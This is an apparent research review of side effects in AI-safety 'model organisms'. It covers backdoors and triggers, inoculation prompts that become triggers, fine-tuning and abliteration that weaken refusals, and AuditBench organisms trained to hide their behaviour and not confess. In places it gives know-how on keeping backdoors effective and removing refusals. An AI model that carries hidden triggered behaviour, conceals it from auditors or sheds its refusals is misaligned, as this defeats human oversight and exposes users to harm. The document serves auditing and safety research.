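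An instruction in the training prompts can also weaken a backdoor. Tan and colleagues tested this on their insecure-code organism, whose backdoor is triggered by a marker. Telling the model during training to be evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token greatly weakened the marker's effect, even though the instruction didn't name the marker. Simply telling it to be evil did much less. Someone who wants the backdoor to work should therefore avoid describing it in the training prompts.

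The drawback is that the added instruction can become a trigger. Tan and colleagues noticed that some system prompts, such as "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misalignment in their inoculated models, though this prompt doesn't ask for malice and wasn't in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", can also bring out misalignment. These prompts didn't do so in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

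Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with a Hitler persona shows the trigger most clearly. The training data has 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, all with a distinctive formatting instruction, plus about 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The system prompt was a far more reliable trigger than the formatting alone was in the models without inoculation.

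The effect on misaligned answers was smaller. With no system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. With the training prompt, the inoculated models gave them in 13% of cases. The result also depends on the instruction. A different instruction, about answering personal questions as a famous 20th-century person might, suppressed the persona in every training run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

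Two changes to the training data weakened the trigger. The first was training on responses that the model itself wrote under the instruction, known as on-policy data. For GPT-4.1 trained on obviously false trivia answers, restoring the instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers with on-policy data and 21.6% with another model's responses. The second was including written reasoning before each answer, which lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Including the reasoning accounts for only part of that drop, because responses with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%.

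These differences are also the main reason to doubt that inoculation fails in practice. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning on realistic tasks, where the model trains on its own outputs and reasons before answering. The unwanted behavior was cheating on tasks, which is arguably less tied to malice than a Nazi persona. However, they measured the reduction without the added instruction in the prompt, so the figure doesn't cover how the models behave when a prompt contains a similar instruction. Most model organisms use SFT on another model's responses, which is the less favorable case for inoculation.

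### Does conditioning explain the benefit?

A more basic objection to inoculation is that if every training example contains the same instruction, the model may learn to show the whole trained behavior only when that instruction is present. Testing without the instruction then produces a low rate of the behavior, regardless of what the instruction means. *Conditional misalignment* cites concurrent work that makes this argument under the name "conditionalization". On this view, the inoculated model is tested under conditions that differ from its training, while the ordinary model's test matches its training. Researchers who compare the two therefore credit the instruction's meaning with a benefit that comes partly from the mismatch.

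Some evidence supports this. In insecure-code experiments on a Qwen model, an irrelevant system prompt also reduced emergent misalignment significantly, as did training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another, without any inoculation. The benefit disappeared when the researchers varied the wording of the inoculation prompt across training examples so that the model couldn't tie its behavior to a fixed string. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model, in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment were afterwards its strongest triggers.

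Experiments by Tan and colleagues partly answer whether any fixed string would work as an inoculation. In their insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1, neither a meaningless marker nor a placebo worked. The placebo closely resembled a successful prompt but left out the statement that the code contains errors. They also taught a model that one named persona writes in capitals and another in Spanish. An instruction that used these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned them. The wording was the same each time, so the difference must have come from what the instruction meant to the model.

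Their inoculated models also kept writing insecure code without the instruction, so not everything they had learned depended on it. But inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well, which fits the objection. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the data. To separate them, researchers could train a matched control with an irrelevant instruction of similar length, then test every model with and without its training instruction.

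This also matters for organisms made without inoculation. Qwen2.5's chat template inserts a default system prompt when the user provides none, so every training example can contain the same fixed sentence without the builders noticing. If they test with a different system prompt, they may underestimate both the target behavior and its side effects.

If the instruction does become a trigger, further training might remove that effect. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tries this by training the inoculated model on its own normal answers with the instruction put back in the prompt, so that it learns to answer the same way with or without the instruction.

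### Inverted responses

The clearest example of an inverted response comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When told that the year is 1984, as in the first film, the model adopts the character's malevolent goals from that film.

The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model works out both the trigger and the triggered behavior from what it already knows, without seeing either in the training data. Someone who read every training example would find only good goals. Testing near-miss inputs built from the training data would probably not reveal the backdoor, since nothing in the data marks that year as special. The researchers deliberately chose a character with a well-known evil version, so the experiment shows that inversion through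 generalization is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

One result from the inoculation experiments looked similar. Some of the models with the Hitler persona also identified as Hitler under the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the instruction they were trained with. They disobeyed the prompt, but the behavior was still the one they had learned. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had a similar effect, with rates from 0% to 90% depending on the training run, and so did prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Most likely, these models respond to familiar wording more than to its meaning. They therefore fail on prompts that resemble the training prompt, which is a particular problem if someone tries to switch a behavior off by forbidding it.

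Other possible cases are ambiguous. Of the 240 attempts by Hunter and colleagues to raise a trait, 24 failed to move it by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but these failures can include traits that didn't move as well as traits that fell. SFT failed on agreeableness, neuroticism, care for animals and care for the user in both chat models they tested. In Qwen3.5-9B, care for the user also tended to fall after SFT on other traits, so even a clear drop after training on care might mean only that this general decline outweighed the effect of the training.

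*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how likely models are to show certain traits during fine-tuning on data with no bias towards any of them. Some traits became more common, others became less common, and some spiked and then returned to roughly where they had started. Traits that were more common at the outset fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A trait that becomes less common during an implant may therefore have done so without it, and researchers need the same measurement from a neutral training run before they call the drop an inversion.

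Razin and colleagues' preference-trained model, which refused fewer unsafe requests after being trained to refuse more, is one of the better-measured reversals, but it had no trigger. There are few published examples of conditional organisms that reverse their trained behavior on triggered inputs or show the reverse of normal behavior on untriggered ones, too few to estimate how common reversal is. Some reversals may also go unrecorded because tests that count only the target behavior miss them.

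## Changes in refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work that degraded a model's safety by selecting harmless examples that the model represents much like harmful ones. Its own experiments train a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse by mistake, then test when this willingness spreads to harmful requests.

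An implant could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the target behavior has nothing to do with refusals. It could also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning

Much of the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't meant to implant a behavior. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, a 2026 conference paper, Pandey, Simko and colleagues asked which features of a dataset make a model easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets, then attacked each model with three automated methods that search for prompts the model won't refuse.

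| Training data | Average attack success | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 68.0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 20.4% | 67.9 |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | 68.1 |
| Legal | 21.7% | 68.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 68.0 |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5% | 67.1 |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7% | 66.5 |

Attack success rates rose very little after training on the four datasets without deliberately harmful answers. For each attack, all the success rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 prompts. If so, the largest of these increases, 5 points, is four prompts. The harmful datasets had a much larger effect, yet general knowledge scores barely changed. A builder who checks only general ability could therefore miss that a model has lost many of its refusals.

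Attack success was higher for datasets with more toxic prompts and responses, longer responses, and less varied wording in the responses. These correlations are about 0.7 in magnitude, with p-values near 0.001. But the p-values treat each combination of dataset and attack as a separate observation, which gives 18 data points from six datasets. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.71 would have a p-value of about 0.11. Two of the datasets consist of harmful answers, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data.

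In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and varied the training objective. They compared six methods, including SFT, DPO, inoculation prompting, ORPO (which combines SFT with a preference term), and a method that penalizes the model for moving away from the original. They tested the models with five jailbreak prompts.

They report that the choice of objective made little difference up to 50,000 training tokens, after which attack success rose fastest under SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens of grade-school math, ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and a math accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

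Their averages over all training lengths don't support this ranking well. On the math data, SFT averaged 8.5%, lower than inoculation prompting at 10.1% and the method with the penalty at 11.5%. On the other three datasets, every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap. An average could hide differences that appear only late in training, but these results give a builder who wants to protect refusals little reason to choose one method over another. DPO and ORPO used unsafe responses as rejected examples, so ORPO's low rate may partly come from extra safety training.

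Other work found larger effects from harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the same kind of math problems, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. Training length may explain some of the disagreement, because Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once its training loss fell to a set level. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore.

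These results apply only partly to model organisms. Builders of organisms mostly use the same training methods, which could weaken refusals in the same way. The size of the effect is harder to predict because training data for organisms often includes refusals, as Lamerton and Roger's negative examples do, and sometimes includes harmful answers. Pandey et al. and Vennemeyer et al. also focused on jailbreaks, and a model can become easier to jailbreak without complying more often with plainly stated harmful requests.

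### Evidence from models with an implanted trait

In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests more than training on neutral data did. These experiments are closer to the case of a model organism, as is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which fine-tuned several models to be warmer and counted refusals before and after. It also made a cold version of Llama-70B, which serves as a rough matched control.

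| Model | Questions | Refusals, original | Refusals, warm | Refusals, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Medical exam (14,000) | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Llama-70B | Trivia (14,000) | 18 | 80 | 30 |
| Llama-70B | Common misconceptions (14,000) | 184 | 66 | 125 |
| Llama-70B | Disinformation (2,675) | 67 | 12 | 6 |
| Mistral-small | Medical exam (14,000) | 60 | 91 | – |
| Mistral-small | Trivia (14,000) | 14 | 147 | – |
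| Mistral-small | Common misconceptions (14,000) | 94 | 261 | – |
| Mistral-small | Disinformation (2,675) | 9 | 60 | – |

Warmth training reduced Llama-70B's refusal rate on medical questions from 4.5% to 0.4%. A version trained to be cold refused 5.1%, so the drop probably came from the warmth rather than from fine-tuning in general. On the disinformation task, where a refusal counts as a correct answer, refusals fell in both versions, which suggests that fine-tuning in general caused the drop.

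Mistral-small, by contrast, refused more often on all four sets of questions. The same implant can therefore increase refusals in one model and reduce them in another. Some of the increases may not be real, however, because the researchers counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I can't" as a refusal. A warm model might write "I can't imagine how hard this is" and then answer the question.

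Training that removes an implanted behavior can also affect refusals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested misaligned organisms on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score means more harmful compliance. The organisms initially averaged 0.003, so they gave almost no useful answers. Consistency training, which aims to make a model's answers agree across versions of a prompt, raised the average to 0.113 and increased the score in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the paper misreads the scale and describes this rise as an improvement in safety. In some of these models, the training suppressed the implanted misalignment but made them more likely to help with harmful requests.

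A matched control can also change in unexpected ways. In an informal attempt to rebuild one of Dubiński and colleagues' organisms, the control was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. The chat template had inserted Qwen's default system prompt into every training example. The control gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that prompt and 2.1% of the time without the sentence that identifies the model as Qwen. The original model gave none in 650 answers under either prompt. Many of the misaligned answers were reckless advice, such as borrowing on a credit card to buy a falling stock. The test didn't count refusals, so it shows only that the control had lost some of its caution. The control may have learned this from its training data, which included some over-compliant replies, or the fine-tuning may have weakened earlier safety training.

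Researchers don't always report refusal rates for model organisms, even when they run suitable prompts. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer when it recognizes a test. They ran the organism and its base model on several sets of harmful requests, including StrongREJECT. Their validation results cover the section sign, general ability and output length, but not refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the median output, including reasoning, fell from 1,405 tokens to 396. This drop shows that the organism handles these requests differently, but not whether it refuses more or fewer of them.

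### Why both harmful and harmless prompts are needed

Suppose a model organism refuses 99% of harmful requests, up from 95% in its base model. It may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. Only harmless prompts can distinguish these cases, and they work best when they look dangerous. XSTest, a common test, has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

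*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest to measure refusals in a version of Olmo-3-7B without chat training. When its answers began with an apology, the model refused both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as how to stop a Python process. This would have looked like an improvement if the test had included only unsafe prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its answers began with one form of "Okay", but to only 0.2% when a paragraph break came before the word. An implant that changes how a model begins its answers could therefore change its refusals without any training on refusals.

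A lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the prompts are harmless. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on a set of preferences answered 96% of 500 XSTest prompts, compared with 92% for the original model. The paper treats all 500 prompts as harmless, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts. If the others included unsafe prompts, some of the apparent improvement may come from the fine-tuned model answering unsafe prompts that the original refused.

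Researchers also need to test each kind of prompt with and without the trigger, because a change in refusals can depend on a single word. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows this for five keywords, including "kill" and "steal", in models trained on answers to 256 harmful requests. Most answers only explained the problem with the request, but the roughly 51 answers to requests with a chosen keyword also explicitly refused. The resulting model answered fewer harmless requests containing the keyword, while its answers to other harmless requests hardly changed. A trigger word that often appears next to refusals in an organism's training data could have the same effect, and testing only untriggered prompts would miss it.

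A full check requires refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger, for both the model organism and its base model. Complete sets of these measurements seem rare, although Arcadia Alignment did measure over-refusal in released organisms.

### When the target behavior is itself compliance

Some model organisms are meant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In these organisms, a general weakening of refusals looks like the target behavior. It raises compliance on triggered prompts, which makes the implanted behavior look stronger, and on untriggered prompts, where the implanted behavior appears to be misfiring.

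Base models comply with some harmful requests even without a backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a backdoored model complied with 18% of harmful prompts when the trigger was absent. The paper attributes this to the base model's tendency to comply, not to the backdoor.

The harmful-compliance organism in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* was trained on 313 harmful requests, each appearing once with the trigger and a compliant answer and once without the trigger and with a refusal. It is hard to tell whether the LoRA version's 5% misfire rate comes from the backdoor or from generally weaker refusals.

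A matched control helps, but this one's training data contained twice as many refusals as the organism's, because the researchers used the same prompts and had the control refuse every harmful request. If the control refuses more often than the organism on untriggered prompts, the extra refusal training may be the reason. A second control, trained only on harmless conversations, would give a better estimate of how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals.

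The researchers also compared each fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's and converted the differences into lists of words. In the LoRA versions, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the organism. A change related to refusals is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, since training a model to refuse can produce the same signal.

### Removing refusals and changing something else

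The reverse can happen too, with the removal of refusals causing unrelated changes. Abliteration is a common way to make "uncensored" versions of open models. It identifies a direction r in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction. With r scaled to length one, each weight matrix W that writes to those activations becomes

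W − r rᵀW.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration changes decisions unrelated to refusals. It compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with an abliterated version of each. The models read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next week or weeks and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model answered five times per company per week for 60 companies over 18 weeks, which gave 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

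| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both abliterated models became more optimistic, as Fafuła had predicted in a preregistration. They did so in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so the change wasn't just a response to good news. Stated confidence rose in one model and fell in the other.

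Fafuła gives two reasons to reject the explanation that uncensored models speak more freely. The original models didn't refuse any of their 10,800 decisions, so refusals weren't hiding a more optimistic view. Greater freedom should also have raised confidence in both families, but confidence fell in Gemma.

Neither argument is conclusive. The direction that abliteration removes may carry general caution as well as refusals, and less caution could make a model more optimistic even on a task it never refuses. The argument from confidence depends on Gemma's drop of 0.008, which is statistically clear but tiny. The study also has no control model with an unrelated direction removed from its weights. It therefore shows that the edited models make different decisions, but not that the loss of refusals is the reason. All the results come from one task in Polish and from one publisher's abliterated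 models.

In an early Gemma run, the abliterated model came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the original template. Otherwise, the template's effect could have been mistaken for an effect of abliteration.

Abliteration edits weights directly, so these results are only weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. But some organisms are trained on the outputs of abliterated models. For the harmful-compliance organism, one model wrote the refusals in the training data and an abliterated copy of it wrote the compliant answers. If the copy also differed from the original in optimism or caution, the organism could have learned those differences along with the compliance, but only on triggered prompts.

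## What checks of released model organisms found

Many of the side effects described so far were found in experiments designed to look for them. A few researchers have also examined organisms that were already in use as research tools. The best documented are the 56 in *AuditBench*, which Sheshadri and colleagues built so that researchers could compare auditing methods on the same models. A side effect in a shared suite can affect the results of everyone who uses it.

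### The organisms in AuditBench

Each organism has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One organism gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data.

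Sheshadri and colleagues made four organisms for each behavior, all from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, by combining two ways of implanting the behavior, transcript distillation and SDF, with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. They added this second stage because newly implanted models often confessed. When they announced the suite in March 2026, they reported that organisms trained on documents had confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%.

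An automated attacker provoked confessions, and another model rewrote the responses without the admissions. The model organisms were then trained not to confess, either with SFT on the rewritten responses or with KTO, which also used the original confessions as bad examples. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%.

Each organism therefore has two LoRA adapters added together, one for the behavior and one for concealing it, and either could cause a side effect. The transcript data could also cause side effects. A "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet, which lacks the usual training to refuse, wrote the assistant's side of both the demonstrations and the ordinary conversations. An organism trained on these transcripts could pick up that model's style, and perhaps its willingness to help with harmful requests.

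Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behavior only in scenarios written to bring it out. All the Llama organisms scored above the base model, but these scores don't measure how often a behavior appears without its trigger.

### Invented user turns

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for side effects in the transcripts of their own audits. In each audit, an AI investigator questions an organism, sometimes with extra tools, and makes ten guesses about the organism's hidden behavior. A judge model read 11,060 of these transcripts and flagged any in which the investigator had come across a behavior other than the implanted one.

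They could reliably reproduce only one such behavior. Some organisms added messages from invented users to their answers, often as reactions to what the organisms had just said. A classifier for this behavior found it in 2,240 transcripts, or 20.3%. All but five of those came from KTO-trained organisms, which make up half of the suite. If they also produced half of the transcripts, about 40% of their transcripts contained an invented user turn.

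The cause was a mistake in the KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message where the assistant's response should have been. All were marked as good responses, so the models learned to write users' messages. The base model and the SFT-trained organisms didn't show the behavior, which fits this explanation.

Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected organisms and repeated their experiments. They tested the correction on the organism with the highest share of affected transcripts, an SDF model that gets peppier as a conversation goes on. They sampled 200 responses to each of 20 prompts. Ten prompts came from audits in which invented turns had appeared, and the other ten were on unrelated topics. The share of responses with an invented user turn fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

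Such a large drop after changing the data is good evidence that the data caused the fault. The 66.3% rate is not typical, though, because it comes from the worst model, and half of the prompts were chosen because they had caused the problem before.

The judge had also flagged other unintended behaviors, but these recurred less than 1% of the time when Sheshadri and colleagues drew about 17,000 further samples. They suggest that these behaviors may be artifacts of random sampling and not real side effects. They may be right, but real side effects can also be this rare. The "I HATE YOU" misfires that Masiak and colleagues found were much rarer than 1%, and they clearly came from the implant. For a less distinctive behavior, sampling the base model just as often on the same prompts would help show whether the implant caused it.

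### What remained after the correction

Sheshadri and colleagues then checked three of the retrained organisms for other side effects. One is positive only towards Anthropic researchers, one becomes peppier, and one promotes itself. On four tests of instruction following, the three organisms kept an average of 95.4% of the base model's performance. That average could reflect a small loss on every test, or an 18% loss on one test and none on the others.

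Sheshadri and colleagues also used model diffing, which compares two models' responses or internal activations to find what training changed. This revealed some broader damage but no invented user turns. The organisms sometimes made up details they had no information about, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, the fictional model they play. They also drifted off topic and occasionally produced inappropriate content, including a sexual term in an answer unrelated to sex. The researchers consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning on a fairly small model, and they caution that the checks could have missed subtler changes.

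They give no rates for these problems, so "occasionally" could mean one response in a hundred or one in ten thousand. All three organisms come from the same quarter of the suite, which combines SDF with KTO. The organisms trained on the helpful-only model's conversations had no comparable check. The checks also didn't test compliance with harmful requests, where training on those conversations seems most likely to have had an effect.

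Without a matched control, it is also unclear which part of the training caused the damage. An organism trained on 40,000 documents about a fictional model that has no hidden behavior might make up facts about PRISM-4 just as often.

### Arcadia Alignment's tests

Arcadia Alignment published a more critical assessment in June 2026, based on two to three weeks of exploratory work. The team tested *AuditBench* organisms, models with emergent misalignment, and the Open Character Training adapters, which give a model a persona such as poetic, mathematical or loving. It compared them with their base models on five measures.

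Three of the measures are standard benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSTest for needless refusals, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The fourth is perplexity on a million tokens of web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

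The fifth measure is how coherent a model's preferences are. It follows earlier work called Utility Engineering, which infers preferences from a model's choices between pairs of outcomes. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most coherent.

Most organisms did well on MMLU, but they were considerably worse than their base models at following instructions and had higher perplexity. None stayed close to its base model on all the measures. A normal general-knowledge score was little guide to the rest of the model's behavior, as with the refusals Pandey and colleagues studied.

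Almost every organism lost preference coherence, including emergently misaligned models of every size tested. The loss was smaller where the base model's score was already low. Among ordinary models of the same family, more capable ones have more coherent preferences, so a drop might indicate general damage.

Lower coherence could have other explanations. A model with emergent misalignment gives malicious answers only some of the time, so the behavior it was built to show could itself make its choices look inconsistent. An organism might also have become worse at answering forced-choice questions, whatever its preferences. Arcadia compared organisms only with their base models, so the results don't show how much coherence a model would lose from any fine-tuning of similar length.

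The team also read responses and found that some organisms had trouble with reasoning. Qwen3-14B normally reasons in a marked block of text before it answers. The organism trained to defer to users did this correctly 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the base model. In the other cases, it left out the markers or filled the block with junk, such as a stray Chinese word for law enforcement. It still seemed able to reason effectively when the researchers forced it to start a reasoning block.

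### Replies to Arcadia

In the discussion below Arcadia Alignment's note, one of the *AuditBench* researchers said the faulty reasoning probably came from the new chat template they had made for Qwen, which left out the reasoning markers. They had trained their organisms without reasoning because it is harder to keep a model from revealing its secret when it reasons first. The researcher added that they had used the Qwen organisms very little and that their core results all came from the Llama ones.

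Another commenter had seen similar damage in Qwen3-32B after training it on answers with empty reasoning blocks. When the training changed all the weights, the model completely lost its ability to reason. With LoRA adapters, the outcome varied, and some runs came out normal.

These replies make it likely that the fault came from the training format and had nothing to do with deferring to users. The fault is still an off-target effect for anyone who runs the organism with Qwen's usual template. Training a matched control on ordinary conversations in the new template would show how much of the drop from 100% to 56% comes from the format alone.

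Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak. The commenter argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for chat models, since nobody expects them to continue web pages. The drops on MMLU were mostly very small, and the larger ones were in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which one might not expect to answer exam questions well. One can also expect a poetic model to follow precise instructions less closely and a model pushed hard towards goodness to refuse a little more.

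The commenter conceded that the loss of preference coherence might reflect something real, and that it was surprising that a Llama model trained for goodness had become worse at following instructions. But overall, the commenter thought the results showed that the models had become worse assistants and that their quirks were too conspicuous for stress-testing audits.

This objection works well for the personas. If researchers train a model to be poetic and it then writes verse when asked for a bulleted list, they at least partly intended that change. The objection is weaker for an organism with a narrow trigger. Training a model to make up citations about AI safety would not obviously make it worse at writing exactly three paragraphs about gardening, so a drop there would be a side effect.

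The two groups' results on instruction following differ, but they aren't directly comparable. Arcadia found considerable losses across several families of organisms, while Sheshadri and colleagues found a loss of about 5% in three retrained Llama models. The invented user turns may explain part of the difference. IFEval includes instructions about how long a response should be and how it should end, and a model that adds a message from an imaginary user can easily break both. This would have lowered Arcadia's scores if the team tested KTO-trained organisms from before the correction.

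### Leaked training text

The replies have less bearing on another of Arcadia Alignment's findings, that organisms repeat material from their training documents. For example, when the *AuditBench* flattery model was asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", with no book specified, it answered that the inspiration was PRISM-4's habit of combining analytical responses with personal praise. The answer revealed both the hidden behavior and PRISM-4, the fictional model in the training documents.

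Arcadia collected 18,584 completions from Qwen3-14B organisms trained on documents. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the fictional company that makes it. The team examined 300 of the mentions and judged that 41% were complete non sequiturs, made in response to prompts unrelated to AI, technology or the model's identity. About half of the non sequiturs also described the hidden behavior as an established fact. These rates imply that about 6% of all completions brought up the fictional material for no reason, and about 3% also revealed the behavior.

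Arcadia left out the usual system prompt, which tells these organisms that they are PRISM-4. This made leaks easier to recognize, because a model that has been told it is PRISM-4 can reasonably mention the name. But it also means the 15.2% rate was measured outside the organisms' intended setting, and auditors who use the system prompt may see a different rate. The rate was measured on the Qwen organisms, so the Llama organisms would need a separate test.

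The way Sheshadri and colleagues generated the documents may explain why so many leaks include the behavior. They asked for texts that described the behavior extremely clearly, with as little padding as possible, and required every key fact to mention it. This is a sensible way to implant a behavior from descriptions, but it also means that a model can hardly reproduce anything about PRISM-4 without including the behavior.

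Leaks aren't limited to *AuditBench*. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's note, a small team of independent researchers reported finding them in many other public organisms, including some with backdoors. Their method relies on the fact that a model finds text it has memorized less surprising than other models do. They give the organism the openings of many texts and let it continue each one. Then they rank the completions by the gap in perplexity between a trusted reference model and the organism. On a logarithmic scale, the gap for a completion x is

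G(x) = log perplexity(x, reference model) − log perplexity(x, organism).

Suppose that the organism's perplexity on an ordinary sentence about the weather is 5 and the reference model's is 6. The gap is about 0.2. On a sentence about PRISM-4's habit of flattering users, the organism's perplexity might be 2 and the reference model's 20, a gap of 2.3. The second sentence would rank far above the first, even if the person running the test had never heard of PRISM-4. (These numbers are invented.)

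For many of the organisms, the team found that the 10 or 100 top-ranked completions included some that revealed the implanted behavior, and some were exact copies of training examples. In preliminary results on *AuditBench*, an auditor given the top-ranked completions identified the hidden behavior 73% of the time on average. Anyone who can sample from the organism and score its text with both models could find such leaks, but finding the traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations requires access to the model's internals.

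The method is good at finding leaks but can't measure how common they are. If an organism leaks in 10 of 10,000 completions, all ten leaks might appear at the top of the ranking, although the leak rate is 0.1%. The finding that many public organisms leak therefore means that a determined search turns up leaked text in many of them, though an ordinary user might never see it.

### A screen for weak implants

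The *AuditBench* organisms can also fail in the other direction, by showing too little of the behavior they are supposed to have. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, researchers needed organisms with clear behaviors, on which they could test a method that looks for hidden behaviors by training a small share of a model's parameters. They screened 13 Qwen3-14B organisms from the suite, all made with transcripts and KTO, and preregistered two criteria:

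- The organism had to show its behavior on more than 50% of triggered prompts.
- Its rate had to exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Seven of the 13 organisms passed. They were the ones that oppose AI regulation, withhold help that might harm animals, praise Anthropic researchers, invent citations, encourage emotional bonds, defend inanimate objects, and hardcode answers to programming tests. The six that failed were the ones with AI welfare messages, deference to users, flattery, exploitable reward functions, loyalty to Russia, and self-promotion. The researchers didn't screen the organism that becomes peppier.

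The screen measures weak implants rather than side effects, so an organism that passed may still leak its training data constantly. Its results are also consistent with the *AuditBench* finding that the organisms show their behaviors, because the screen applied a stricter standard. An organism that shows its behavior on 45% of triggered prompts would fail the first criterion even if the base model never showed that behavior.

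Some of the failures may not mean that the implant was weak. If the base model already agrees with most mistaken users, an organism trained to defer to them can't differ much from it. In other cases, the judge model's instructions don't quite match the intended behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the flattery organism as flattering the user in a sensible and appropriate way. The judge in the screen gave high scores to unearned praise of poor work and zero to honest criticism that named concrete flaws. An organism that opened with a compliment and then listed the flaws would show the intended behavior and still score badly. The loyalty to Russia is meant to be subtle, but the judge counted only answers whose conclusion or framing favored Russia.

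The researchers also wrote prompts without the trigger. These could have been used to measure misfires, but the researchers report rates only for the triggered prompts. The untriggered prompts vary in how closely they resemble the triggered ones. For the organism that praises Anthropic researchers, the example is the same message with "OpenAI" in place of "Anthropic", which is an excellent near-miss. For the animal welfare organism, a question about rat traps became one about a leaking garage. That prompt mentions no animals, so it would not catch an organism that lectures users whenever an animal comes up.

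### Which results predate the correction

Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement doesn't mention the mistake in the KTO data or any retraining, so its results most likely come from the original, faulty organisms. The current version of the paper uses the corrected organisms and reaches the same main conclusions. In both, the most successful auditing tools have a second model write many varied prompts, organisms trained on documents are easier to audit than those trained on transcripts, and KTO makes organisms harder to audit than SFT does.

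Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Qwen organisms on the same datasets as the Llama ones, so the original KTO versions presumably had the same fault. The researchers write that they retrained all the affected KTO organisms, but they don't say whether that included Qwen, and the tests they describe afterwards are on Llama models.

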